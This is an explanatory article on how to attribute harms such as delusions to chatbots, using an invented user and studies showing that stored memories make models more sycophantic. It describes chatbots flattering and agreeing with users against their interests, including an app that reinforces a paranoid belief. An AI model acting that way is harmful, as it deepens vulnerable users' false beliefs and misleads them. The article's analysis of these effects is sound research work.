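# Attributing harm to chatbots when users choose the product and the product adapts to them

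## What it means to attribute a harm to a chatbot

An AI chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose assistants; Replika and Character.AI are companion apps, marketed as friends or partners to talk to. People use both kinds for comfort as well as information. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, 10% reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. News reports describe delusions, suicides and violence that followed long exchanges with a chatbot, and relatives and clinicians have blamed the product. This is a causal claim, and it is hard to check for two reasons. First, people choose which chatbot to use and how much to use it, and lonely or unwell people may choose differently from others. Second, the chatbot adapts its replies to each user, so two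 customers of the same company can end up with rather different products.

In an invented case, Owen is 41, divorced, and works from home in a town where he knows almost nobody. In January he looks at a few chatbots and chooses a companion app because the reviews call it a good listener. He talks to it most evenings. In the second week he mentions that his neighbours may be recording his phone calls, and the app drops the "may be" and saves "User's neighbours record his calls" to his file. From then on, the app adds that line to every conversation he opens. When he mentions a noise in the wall, the reply connects it to the neighbours. By April he spends five hours a day on the app and has stopped answering his sister's calls. In June he goes into hospital, certain that the whole street is watching him.

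Owen's sister thinks the app caused his delusion. He was lonely and a little suspicious, as plenty of people are, and months of agreement turned a worry into a delusion. His doctor isn't so sure. Perhaps Owen was already falling ill in January, and the five hours a day were a symptom. In that case, without the app he would have spent those hours on internet forums and been hospitalized in the same month. Or perhaps the illness and the app fed each other, as the app confirmed each suspicion and Owen returned with a bolder one. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a paper on delusions that emerge or worsen during heavy chatbot use, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) take seriously the possibility that an existing vulnerability leads a person into intensive use, which then worsens the condition.

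This last account does not imply that the blame should be split evenly. If Owen would have stayed out of hospital without the app, then the app was a cause of his breakdown, and so was his vulnerability, just as a fire needs both a spark and dry wood. But the app and his vulnerability could also have reinforced each other for months without changing the outcome. A transcript full of mutual reinforcement is compatible with either case.

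### The parts of a chatbot

"The app" in Owen's story is several components, and he shares only some of them with other users.

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe two phases of training. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. In post-training, the developer adjusts them again, often using people's ratings of sample replies. Raters tend to like replies that agree with them, which is one likely origin of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The parameters are fixed once the company releases the model, so the model itself does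 not change while Owen is typing.

The company writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the prompt in the Claude apps opens every conversation, supplies up-to-date information and encourages certain behaviours, and Anthropic revises it periodically. A companion app's system prompt is a natural place to describe the character that Owen thinks of as his friend. Many products also let the user add custom instructions.

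According to the technical primer in the 2025 preprint of *Technological folie à deux*, the software gives the model its instructions and the entire conversation so far at every turn, and the model generates the next reply from all of it. So by eleven at night, Owen has written a good part of the text the model is replying from.

Without anything further, a new conversation would start from a blank page. Memory changes that: the software keeps information from earlier conversations and gives it to the model in later ones. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a set of tests for memory failures, describe the simplest common design. Each user *u* has a list of short text statements, Mᵤ, which the software has extracted from past chats. When the user sends a new query *q*, the software puts the list in front of it, and the model *f* generates a reply *y*:

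y ~ f(Mᵤ, q)

The sign ~ means that the reply is a random draw, so the same input can yield different wording. The subscript is on the memory list, not the model. Owen and his sister could type the same question into the same *f* and receive different answers because their lists differ.

Commercial systems can draw on much more than a list. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* names past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. The software retrieves earlier material only when that seems likely to improve the answer. Since June 2026, a newer system described in OpenAI's *Dreaming* has also run a background process that condenses many conversations into a summary of the user, which it keeps updating. The announcement compares two replies to a question about what to buy for underwater flash photography. Without memory, the reply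 is a generic checklist, and the user has to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and lights, and recommends a particular trigger. Remembering facts about cameras is useful, but a system like this could just as readily bring Owen's stored fact about his neighbours into later conversations.

| Part | Who or what supplies it | Same for all users? |
|---|---|---|
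| Trained model | The developer | Yes, within one version |
| System prompt | The company | Largely |
| Memory software | The company | Yes, within one version |
| Memory contents | The software, from the user's own chats and files | No |
| Custom instructions | The user | No |
| Current conversation | The user and the model together | No |

Two people who use the same chatbot may not share even the common parts listed in the upper half of the table. Anthropic publishes one version of its core prompt for current models but uses others, for instance in chats with web search on. OpenAI released its June 2026 memory system to paying subscribers in the United States first.

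A chatbot's policy is the rule that turns a conversation history into the chatbot's next message. It includes the model, the instructions and the memory software. The realized conversation is the exchange that took place, which the user and the policy produce jointly. To say that "the model caused the harm" is to blame a component that Owen shares with many people who are well. Each evening he took part in a realized conversation and wrote half of it, so nobody can identify the harm by examining the model alone. The company may still be responsible, because it chose a policy that would respond to a man like Owen in this way.

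Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct what went into a given reply. ChatGPT can list the sources behind a personalized answer, but OpenAI warns that the list may omit some factors that shaped the answer.

### The causal vocabulary

Self-selection means that users choose which chatbot to use, how much and for what, so groups of users differ before any chatbot has affected them. Owen went looking for a good listener because he had nobody to talk to. In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a study of 584 adults who use generative AI, 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or coping advice, compared with 47.0% of those in severe distress. We would expect this pattern if distressed people seek out chatbots, but the percentages alone can't show that the distress came first.

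A confounder is something that affects both which chatbot behaviour a user meets and how the user fares. Owen's isolation is an obvious one, since it led him to the app and would have been bad for him anyway. His suspiciousness is harder to account for because it shapes every message he sends and therefore every reply he gets. By comparison, a patient's character may influence whether she takes a pill, but not what is in it.

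Sometimes the supposed effect is really the cause, which is called reverse causation. Owen's use climbed to five hours a day during the same months that he got worse. A chart of his hours against his symptoms would slope upward whether using the app made him ill or his illness made him use the app more. Comparing when his use and his symptoms began is of limited help, because the early signs of an illness can be faint, and Owen may have had them before he first opened the app.

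Personalization is any change in a chatbot's behaviour toward one user that depends on information about that user. That information can come from memory or from the text of the current conversation. Together, these allow a feedback loop, in which the user's messages change the chatbot's behaviour, which changes the user's next messages. Dohnány and colleagues propose that such a loop can amplify paranoid beliefs: replies strengthen the belief, the user types the stronger belief back in, and it shapes the replies that follow. They call much of their proposal speculative, but if they are right, it is hard to separate the user's contribution to a harm from the chatbot's. Owen's suspicion in March influences the replies he receives that month, but is itself partly a result of the replies he received in February.

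Owen's sister wants to know what would have happened to him under a different, specified condition, which is a counterfactual. The answer can depend on which condition is specified. The alternative could be a general-purpose assistant, the same app with its memory switched off, or evenings free with his sister on the phone. He might have stayed well in one of these and broken down in another, in which case "the app caused it" is true against one comparison and false against the other. People who disagree about a case like his may have different alternatives in mind. Nobody can observe any of these alternatives, because Owen lived through that spring only once.

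Randomization, which lets chance determine who gets what, is the standard remedy for self-selection. Suppose a researcher flipped a coin for each of a thousand people like Owen, gave the app to those who got heads, and had the others wait six months. The two groups would be alike on average in isolation, in suspicion and in traits that nobody thought to measure, so any later difference between them, beyond what chance would produce, would come from the offer of the app. But the coin flip doesn't determine what people then type, and two people who both got heads would have different conversations because of differences between them. For this reason, as Fresh and Shin (2026) point out in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, random assignment reveals the effect of the assignment but doesn't by itself reveal the effect of the conversation that follows.

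### Three claims that people run together

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of the 10,000 people who use Owen's app, or 3%, develop a delusion within six months, compared with 1% of adults who don't use it. We can't yet conclude from these numbers that the app triples the risk of delusion, though a headline might say so.

These figures support the claim that harm is more common among the app's users than among non-users. Self-selection could produce that whole difference, even if the app contributed nothing.

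Whether the app raises the risk of harm depends on how many of the 10,000 users would have developed a delusion without it. If 300 would have, the app has no effect on the total, and the excess over the general population reflects who signs up. If 200 would have, the app has raised the risk in this group from 2% to 3%, which is serious but much less than a tripling. Comparing users with the general population can also hide harm. An app popular with cheerful, well-connected people could have a lower rate of delusions among its users than the general population has and still raise the risk for everyone who uses it.

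Even exact knowledge of both totals is not enough to settle whether the app caused Owen's harm. In the version where 300 users became ill, 200 would have become ill without the app. If the app never protected anyone, it caused 100 of the 300 illnesses, and a patient picked at random has a one-in-three chance of being among those 100. But the app may also have protected some people. Dohnány and colleagues note that some users credit chatbots with easing suicidal thoughts. If the app kept 50 people well who would otherwise have become ill, then only 150 of the 300 patients would have become ill regardless. The app caused the other 150 illnesses, and the chance rises to one in two, even though the totals are the same. If the app protected all 200, it caused all 300 illnesses.

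By the same arithmetic, an app with no effect on the total could have ruined fifty lives and rescued fifty others. A company with evidence that its app does not increase risk on average should therefore not advertise that the app has never hurt anyone.

Which claim matters depends on who is asking. A developer mostly needs a narrow form of the claim about risk, one that compares two versions of the same product: would users like Owen fare better if the memory software saved less, or kept the "may be"? A regulator weighing restrictions on companion apps also needs the claim about risk, but measured against whatever people would do instead, which may well be to open a different chatbot. The plain count is also useful to a regulator, because an app where people in distress gather is a sensible place to offer a crisis line, whatever caused the distress.

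A court hearing a suit over Owen's breakdown has to decide whether the app caused it. Even if his sister proved that the app raised the risk across all 10,000 users from 2% to 3%, the chance that it caused Owen's illness could, on those figures alone, be anywhere from one in three to certainty. To narrow that range, she would need evidence about Owen himself, such as what he believed in December and how he behaved in the weeks when he didn't use the app.

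## Theory: when "the model caused the harm" has a definite answer

Statisticians write counterfactuals down as potential outcomes. Let Y be 1 if a person goes into hospital with a delusion within six months, and 0 otherwise. Before Owen signs up for anything, he has one value of Y for each product he might use: Y(companion) and Y(assistant). The effect of the companion on him, relative to a general assistant, is the difference between the two. Nobody can see both values for the same man, so researchers usually aim for an average over a stated population:

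E[Y(companion) − Y(assistant)]

An average like this, with its population and two conditions specified, is an estimand, the exact causal quantity a study is designed to estimate.

Suppose a researcher flips a coin to decide who gets which product. She can observe the harm rate among people who drew the companion. She wants the rate that would have occurred if everybody had drawn it, and two steps take her there:

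E[Y | drew companion] = E[Y(companion) | drew companion] = E[Y(companion)]

The first equality assumes consistency, which means that the outcome we see in people who got the companion is Y(companion). The second holds because the coin flip is unrelated to anyone's health, so the people who drew the companion are a fair sample of everyone in the study. She does the same for the assistant and subtracts. She also needs each product to have some chance of being drawn, and each person's outcome to be independent of what other people drew.

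Under consistency, if a man takes an aspirin and dies, his outcome under aspirin is death. Hernán and Robins's textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) uses this example to warn that the condition is less simple than it looks, because a single label can cover several different treatments. "The companion" seems to be such a label. By April, Owen's copy of the app brings up his neighbours, while another customer's asks about her marathon training. If those are different treatments, it is unclear what Y(companion) refers to.

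### What randomization settles

Fresh and Shin, political scientists at Duke University, distinguish several things people may mean when they call a conversation a cause. The table applies the main ones to Owen's app.

| Effect of | Question | Does randomizing the product answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Do people fare worse if a researcher gives them this app and not another? | Yes |
| Policy | Do people fare worse under this rule for replying than under another rule? | Yes, if the rule stays fixed |
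| One message | Would a different reply about the noise in the wall have changed the outcome, given the same conversation up to then? | No |
| Feature | Does agreement, as a trait of conversations, do harm? | No |
| Realized conversation | Would a different exchange from January to June have changed the outcome? | No |

Assignment is whatever the researcher randomizes, which may combine a policy with an opening message or a brand name. Its effect is an intention-to-treat effect, which counts everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who hardly open the app.

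Fresh and Shin imagine a study of civility to show why the answers in the table change halfway down. A researcher randomly assigns people to a chatbot instructed to be either civil or uncivil, then asks what they think of democratic institutions. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll are both assigned the uncivil chatbot, which opens both conversations the same way. The therapist calms the conversation down, and her transcript ends up fairly polite. The troll replies with an insult, and his conversation becomes even less civil.

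Suppose half the participants resemble the therapist and score 70 out of 100 for trust in institutions, half resemble the troll and score 40, and no chatbot changes anyone's score. The coin flip splits both types evenly between the groups, so each group averages 55 and the difference is correctly zero. If the researcher then sorts the uncivil group by transcript, the hostile conversations belong to the trolls, who average 40, and the polite ones to the therapists, who average 70. She would be wrong to report that hostile conversations lower trust by 30 points, because trolls and therapists differed by that much before they talked to a chatbot.

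It is easy to make the same mistake with chat logs from people who came to harm. Suppose the chatbot agreed most with the users who later had the worst breakdowns. The agreement may have caused the breakdowns, or users who were already becoming deluded may have given the chatbot more delusions to agree with. Randomly assigning the product at sign-up doesn't help with this comparison, because the conversations happen after the assignment.

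The policy effect avoids the problem because the rule is chosen at random before the user types anything. But it is a very coarse measure. An app might harm people by confirming their suspicions, keeping them up late, or replacing phone calls from a sister, and the policy effect combines these harms into one number. Two policies could have the same average effect but produce quite different conversations.

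### Single messages and features

Owen's sister may care less about averages than about one reply, the one that connected a noise in the wall to the neighbours. Write H for the history of the conversation up to that point, *a* for the reply he got and *a′* for a harmless one about old pipes. The effect of the message is then

E[Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′)]

which compares two continuations of the same conversation. Fresh and Shin's Proposition 1 states that the observed difference between people who received *a* and people who received *a′* equals this effect plus a bias, because the two groups reached that point with different histories. A user's traits affect what he types, which makes up the history, which determines the next message. The same traits also affect how he fares. Most people who mention a noise in the wall get the advice about pipes. Owen got the other reply because he had already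 told the app about his neighbours, so a comparison of the two groups largely compares suspicious people with unsuspicious ones.

Fresh and Shin argue in their appendix that comparing only people with the same history can still leave the bias in place if some hidden trait influences both the next message and the outcome. That is plausible for human conversation partners, who notice things that no transcript records. With a chatbot, it depends on how complete the record is. Fresh and Shin define a policy as generating each message from the history, so if the record contains everything the model received, including the system prompt and the memory file, a hidden trait can affect the message only through what is in the record. A company could keep such a record, but an outside researcher with exported transcripts doesn't have one.

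Even with a complete record, comparing people is difficult because hardly any two share a history. After three months, nobody else has had Owen's conversation, so there is nobody to compare him with. Researchers can group histories into broad types, such as low, medium and high civility, but the comparison is fair only if the grouping captures everything that affects both the next message and the outcome. They can also randomize the next message at chosen moments, which gives a sound answer for those moments but little information about the rest of the conversation.

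The same words can also amount to different treatments. In one of Fresh and Shin's examples, a chatbot tells two people that it understands their concern about democratic institutions. This comes across as sincere after a long, respectful exchange but as sarcasm after a string of dismissive replies.

Features such as agreement or warmth add a measurement problem, because somebody has to decide which replies count as agreement. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, call such a rule a codebook function. It compresses a text into a simple measure, for example by reducing a political candidate's biography to whether the candidate is a lawyer. They stress that no single codebook is correct for every purpose. One codebook might count "that sounds frightening" as agreement with Owen and another as sympathy, so two studies of sycophancy could reach different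 results while both being right about what they measured.

Features of a reply also tend to vary together. An agreeable reply may be warmer and longer than a disagreeable one, so even a researcher who randomizes whole messages can't tell which feature caused the effect. Adding up a user's exposure over six months doesn't remove this ambiguity. Fresh and Shin consider using random assignment as an instrumental variable for the feature. This requires the assignment to affect the outcome only through that feature and to shift everyone's conversation in the same direction. Someone who responds to rudeness with extra courtesy would violate the second requirement.

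### Memory as part of a fixed rule

The policy effect looks like the most promising target, but it presupposes a well-defined policy. Fresh and Shin's Assumption 5 requires that the policy a person draws determine the conversational process, and that neither other people's interactions nor prior conversations alter that policy. They list updates, conversational memory and shared retrieval (looking things up in a store common to many users) as threats to this assumption. Read strictly, it fails for almost any product that people use for months. For example, what Owen's app tells him in April depends on what he typed in January.

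Most of this difficulty disappears if we treat all of Owen's exchanges with the app, from sign-up to June, as one long conversation. His January chats are then part of the history, and the memory software is part of the rule that turns the history into the next message. Owen's memory list is the output of that software when it runs on his past. The rule might be "save what users report about their lives, and mention it when it seems relevant". The same rule leads the app to mention the neighbours to Owen and a marathon to a runner. A company can assign that rule to people at random, and Y(companion) means a person's outcome under it.

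*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernán, 2011) supports this step with work on medical treatments. It considers surgery that any of several surgeons might perform, with different results. VanderWeele and Hernán call a treatment and the rule, possibly unknown, that decides which version each patient gets a "policy". They prove that researchers can estimate the average effect of a policy without knowing who got which version. The estimate compares the results if everyone had surgery, each from the surgeon they would have ended up with, to the results if everyone had the alternative, each in the version they would have ended up with.

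In a randomized trial, the result holds without further adjustment. If people choose their own treatment, researchers have to adjust for the usual confounders and for anything that influences both the choice of treatment and the version received. For instance, a habit of typing long messages could draw a person to companion apps and also give the memory software more to store. A study that ignored this habit could misestimate the app's effect, even if long messages are harmless in themselves.

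The rule for assigning versions can matter more than the versions themselves. *Causal Inference* describes two imaginary trials of the same operation, with identical patients and identical written protocols that don't specify which surgeons treat which patients. In one trial, experienced surgeons treat the high-risk patients, and almost nobody dies. In the other, patients are assigned regardless of risk, and many high-risk patients treated by inexperienced surgeons die. Chatbots could differ in the same way. An audit of average tone would find no difference between two apps that produce equal numbers of cautious and agreeable replies, even if one is cautious with users who sound paranoid and the other is agreeable with those users.

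With this approach, the estimate applies only to the rule in force during the study. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that a treatment can do better than the alternative on average even when some rarely used version of the alternative would have done better than every version of the treatment. So if a trial found that a companion app did more harm than a general assistant, the result would not show that a version of the app that remembered less would also do more harm.

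It also matters whether people chose the treatment or were assigned it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2020) uses breastfeeding as an example. Mothers assigned to start by a trial may continue for a different length of time, or supplement differently, than mothers who choose to start, so their babies' weights may differ. Similarly, someone given a companion app by a researcher may talk to it about the weather, while Owen told his about the neighbours. Both would be using the same policy, but a trial of people with no interest in a companion could miss what happens to people who went looking for one.

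Updates do break the rule. If the company replaces the memory system in March, people who joined in January and people who joined in April have had different treatments under one name. A researcher could define the treatment as whatever the company shipped between January and June. That definition is definite enough, but nobody can repeat the treatment, and its effect predicts little about the product on sale in December.

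Learning across users is a more serious problem. Fresh and Shin imagine a chatbot that discovers which arguments work on people who distrust elections and then tries them on the next such person. If Owen's app learned from its other customers like this, his outcome would depend on who else had signed up and what they had typed. Y(companion) would then no longer have a single value for him, so one of the conditions for the coin-flip calculation would fail. Ordinary randomness in the replies doesn't cause this problem. If the same history can produce different messages on different evenings, the outcome under the policy is an average over the conversations the policy could have generated.

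### Three things to blame

"The model" in "the model caused the harm" can mean the trained model, the whole product, or the user-specific state, which is the chatbot after it adapted to one person. Testing the claim requires a different alternative to compare each of these with.

To decide whether a trained model caused harm, we have to compare it with another trained model in the same app, with the same system prompt and memory software, since an app without a model isn't a chatbot. The answer may not carry over to other apps. A sycophantic model might do little damage in an app that remembers nothing between conversations, but a lot in one that stores the user's suspicions as facts and feeds them back into later conversations. A finding that a model caused harm should therefore name the product in which people used it.

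Blaming the whole product means blaming the policy, compared with a different product or no chatbot at all. A randomized trial can test this version most directly. It also fits how companies make decisions, since one company usually picks the model, writes the instructions and decides what the memory software saves, even when it licenses the model from someone else.

When people talk about what a chatbot "turned into", they often mean the user-specific state. For Owen, this consists of his memory file, his custom instructions and the conversation so far. The software compiled the memory file from Owen's messages, and different messages would have produced a different file. Blaming the state therefore partly means blaming Owen's messages, though this doesn't excuse the company.

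The state is also a strange thing to call a treatment. An engineer could copy Owen's file into a stranger's account, but the chatbot would then keep asking her about neighbours she had never complained about, and she would probably think it was broken. The file affected Owen because it matched what he already half believed.

### The objection from obesity

Epidemiologists have argued for years about whether a state can have a definite effect, and their standard example is body weight. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) contend that observational studies of obesity and mortality fail the consistency condition because they compare people with different body mass indexes without specifying how anyone would get from one index to another. Different methods could lead to different death rates at the same index. *Causal Inference* illustrates this with Zeus, whose outcome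 after gaining 20 kilograms by the age of 40 has no single value because it depends on how he gains them. He dies of a heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but has no fatal heart attack before 50 if he gains it by eating more.

A sceptic could make the same complaint about Owen. Suppose someone claims that he would have stayed well if his chatbot had not become what it was by April. The chatbot could have been different because an engineer deleted a line from his file in March, because the software kept the "may be" in January, or because Owen never brought up his neighbours. In the last case he may simply be a less suspicious man, who would have done better with any app. A similar claim about his five hours a day would be just as vague. The company could have capped his use, his sister could have taken his phone, or he could have grown bored, and the outcomes might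 have been very different from one another.

Comparing heavy users with light users leaves the intervention vague and makes the vagueness harder to notice. *Causal Inference* notes that a simple comparison of obese and non-obese people corresponds to a trial in which obese people become thin instantly, perhaps by massive liposuction. The equivalent chatbot trial would turn five-hour users into half-hour users overnight, without specifying how.

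Pearl (2018), in a reply also titled *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects the complaint. He defines the effect of a state as what would follow if a minimal, idealized intervention set that state and left everything else alone, even if nobody could carry out the intervention. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing its volume, temperature or amount of gas, yet we talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the ride. Researchers also want to know the effect of smoking on cancer, even if a government can change only cigarette advertising. The biological effect is stable across countries and helps predict what many policies would do.

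Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) object in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* that, under the strict view, high blood pressure and inherited cancer genes would no longer count as causes, and epidemiologists would be left studying only interventions. Their later *Authors' Reply to* VanderWeele and other critics (Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce, 2016) adds that the strict view never makes clear what an intervention is or what makes one well defined.

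The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. *Causal Inference* accepts that no description of a treatment is complete. A study of running needn't record whether people run clockwise round the park, because experts agree that the direction makes no difference, though they could be wrong. Likewise, *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) explains that consistency allows people to have different versions of an exposure, as long as the variation makes no meaningful difference to its effect. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* (2024) adds that arguably no exposure in epidemiology meets the condition in its strictest sense, so researchers should state which kinds of change their estimate combines.

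Pearl seems right that a state can have an effect even if nobody knows how to bring the state about. But his definition relies on a model of which things respond to which, like the one physicists have for tyres. Nobody has such a model for a man and a chatbot that have been shaping each other's sentences since January, so the sceptics' demand is good advice for their combined state.

The memory file alone is a better-defined cause than obesity. An engineer can delete one line and leave the rest of the app untouched, which comes close to Pearl's idealized intervention. "Delete the line about the neighbours on 1 March, and stop the software from saving it again" is a well-defined treatment, and a company could randomize it among users whose files contain similar lines. The definition has to include the date because by March Owen has spent weeks reading replies based on that line, and deleting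 it won't make him forget them.

*Causal Inference* suggests testing claims of this kind by describing the randomized trial that would settle them, even if nobody could run it. The description must specify who is eligible, what each group receives, how people are assigned to groups, which outcome counts, and when follow-up starts and ends. "The model harmed its users" fails this test. "Among adults who signed up in January, the companion with its memory on led to more hospital admissions by the end of June than the same companion with its memory off" passes, whether or not it is true.

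### Selection and effect in a worked example

Once the alternatives are specified, we can calculate how much of the difference between two products comes from who uses them. Suppose users are either steady or vulnerable, and researchers can tell which at sign-up. All the numbers below are invented.

| | General assistant | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate, steady users | 1% | 1% |
| Harm rate, vulnerable users | 5% | 6% |
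| Vulnerable share of users | 10% | 40% |
| Harm rate, all users | 1.4% | 3.0% |

The companion's memory accounts for the extra point among vulnerable users: with the memory off, their rate would be 5% on the companion too. Suppose also that users of the same kind are interchangeable, so a vulnerable user of the companion would have faced a 5% risk on the assistant. The bottom row is then a weighted average:

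A: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%

Companion: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3.0%

A newspaper could accurately report that the harm rate on the companion is more than double the rate on the assistant. To find out how much of this the companion caused, move its users to the assistant and leave everything else about them as it was:

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%

They would still have fared much worse than the assistant's present users. Selection accounts for 1.2 percentage points (2.6 minus 1.4) of the 1.6-point gap, and that part would remain if everybody used the same product. The other 0.4 points (3.0 minus 2.6) are the companion's effect on the people who use it.

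Moving people the other way gives a different figure. If the assistant's users all switched to the companion, their harm rate would be

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%

which is only 0.1 points higher than before. The companion's behaviour is the same in both calculations. Its effect is four times as large among its own users because four times as many of them are vulnerable.

*Causal Inference* makes the general point that "there is not such a thing as the causal effect of treatment". In its imaginary example of heart transplants in Zeus's extended family, half of the twenty members die with or without the operation, so it makes no difference overall. But it raises the death rate from 40% to 60% among the women and lowers it from 60% to 40% among the men.

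Both of our figures are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes. If a regulator closed the companion and its users all moved to the assistant, the harm rate among them would fall by 0.4 percentage points, or 400 people per 100,000. If the assistant's developer copied the companion's memory system, and this reproduced the companion's effect, the harm rate among the assistant's users would rise by 0.1 percentage points, or 100 people per 100,000. The smaller effect could still involve more people if the assistant has more users. With 100,000 people on the companion and a million on the assistant, closing the companion would prevent 400 cases, and copying its memory system would cause 1,000.

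The calculation depends on sorting people by how vulnerable they were before they used either product. If a researcher instead measured vulnerability in April, after the companion had made some steady users vulnerable, she would classify them as vulnerable and attribute some of the harm the companion caused to selection.

### Why the blame has no unique shares

One might try to divide the blame for an individual user in the same way, by asking how much of the excess risk is due to the person and how much to the memory. A vulnerable user of the companion has a 6% risk, and a steady user with the memory off has a 1% risk, so the excess to divide is 5 points.

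| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Steady user | 1% | 1% |
| Vulnerable user | 5% | 6% |

If we start at the bottom right and remove the memory, the risk falls from 6% to 5%, so the memory accounts for 1 percentage point. If we then remove the person's vulnerability, the risk falls from 5% to 1%, so it accounts for 4 points.

If we start again from 6% and remove the vulnerability first, the risk falls to 1%, so the person accounts for all 5 points. Removing the memory after that changes nothing, because memory does not harm steady users, so its share is zero.

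Both subtractions are right. They disagree because one of the five points requires both vulnerability and memory, so removing either one first eliminates that point. For the same reason, the separate effects add up to more than the 5-point excess. Removing memory alone would lower the risk by 1 point and removing vulnerability alone would lower it by 5, for a total of 6. If memory had also added a point for steady users, raising their risk to 2%, both orders would have attributed 4 points to vulnerability and 1 to memory.

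So a company's expert witness could testify that the user's vulnerability accounts for the entire excess, and the family's expert could testify that the memory accounts for a fifth of it, without either making an error. Better data wouldn't settle their disagreement, since both experts already know all four rates exactly. They could agree to average the results from the two orders, which gives 4.5 points to the person and half a point to the memory. Economists use a similar rule to divide the gains from a joint venture. The rule may divide money fairly, but no experiment could show that 4.5 points is the person's true share of the harm.

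Owen's case is messier than the table, which treats vulnerability as something people already have at sign-up. A feedback loop changes his vulnerability month by month, so anyone who wants to attribute a share of the harm to "the person" has to choose a date at which to measure it. If they choose an early date, they attribute more of the later damage to the app. If they choose a late one, they count beliefs that the app helped to form as part of Owen's share.

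A developer doesn't need the shares. It can't make Owen less lonely or less suspicious before he signs up, so it can only remove the chatbot's memory. Switching memory off lowers the risk for vulnerable users from 6% to 5%, or one fewer person harmed per hundred.

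## Tests on models: how memory changes what a chatbot says

A developer can test some of its memory system's effects without involving users. A model can answer the same message hundreds of times, and because its parameters are fixed, one answer doesn't affect the next. A researcher can send the message about the noise in the wall with Owen's memory file attached, send it again without the file, and compare the replies. Nobody chose a product or fell ill between the two runs, so self-selection can't explain a difference in the replies.

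Let S be a score for a reply, say 1 if it endorses a suspicion without evidence and 0 if it doesn't. With *q* for the message, M for the memory list and *f* for the model, the effect of the memory on the reply is

E[S(f(M, q))] − E[S(f(∅, q))]

where ∅ is an empty list and the averages run over the model's random draws. For a person, researchers never see both halves of a difference like this. For a model, they can estimate both as precisely as they like by running it more times. The price is that S describes a piece of text, and Owen's health appears nowhere in the formula.

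### Adding a user's history

Some of the most realistic histories come from Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 students at US colleges spend two weeks asking a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask one. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. Jain and colleagues then gave these histories to five models, along with ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that all ten people behaved badly. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong.

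Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from them. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies, no history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
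| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three of the models, the distilled profile had a far larger effect than the complete record it came from. This may be partly because the profiles came with a prompt about personalizing the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect may matter more than the information itself. The 45-point effect for Gemini is therefore the combined effect of a profile and an instruction to use it. Commercial products may well combine the two in the same way, but a developer would want to know which one to change.

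*Recalling Too Well* (2026) partly separates the effects of the memories' contents and the instructions that accompany them. On science questions, conditions with extracted memories averaged 2.38 times the sycophancy rate of conditions with the raw chat history, and conditions with the memory prompt averaged 1.84 times. On moral questions the ratios were 1.55 and 1.31. Both the contents and the instructions therefore seem to contribute. Ordinary summaries of the chat produced less sycophancy than extracted memories at every length, so shortening the history does not explain the increase. What the extraction keeps and drops may matter more. Owen's app dropped a "may be", and a summary recording that he was *worried* about his neighbours might have affected the replies less.

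The effect of a memory system depends on the model that uses it, as the bottom two rows of the table show. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly with either kind of history. Llama 4 Scout changed with conversations but not with profiles, perhaps because it builds poor profiles. Jain and colleagues also had to discard 38% of Llama 4 Scout's conversation histories because they made it produce gibberish.

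Pulipaka and colleagues compared how models answer with and without memories of the user. They gave models 200 questions that call for an objective answer, each with a memory list containing some belief or trait of the user that could bias the answer. The 18 models in their main test failed on 59% to 100% of the questions. When five of these models, including the best and the worst, got the same questions with an empty memory list, they failed on about 30% on average.

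A model failed a question if any one of its three attempts was sycophantic, and a search procedure had picked out combinations of memory and question that tend to cause failures. The rates with memory on are therefore a poor guide to how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The comparison is still fair for these 200 questions, since they are the same in both conditions. The 30% rate without memory may be too high, because the model that graded the replies was given the memory list in both conditions and could mark a reply as deferring to a belief that the answering model had never been shown.

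A single misleading sentence in a chatbot's memory can make it more sycophantic. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) put a natural-sounding but mistaken user memory in front of factual questions, and the sycophancy rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested several real memory systems on 1,700 items and found that they tended to fetch memories even when none were relevant to the question. On questions containing a factual mistake, GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 81 out of 100 for resisting the mistake. With each of four memory systems, it scored between 38 and 45.

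### Why researchers attach a stranger's file

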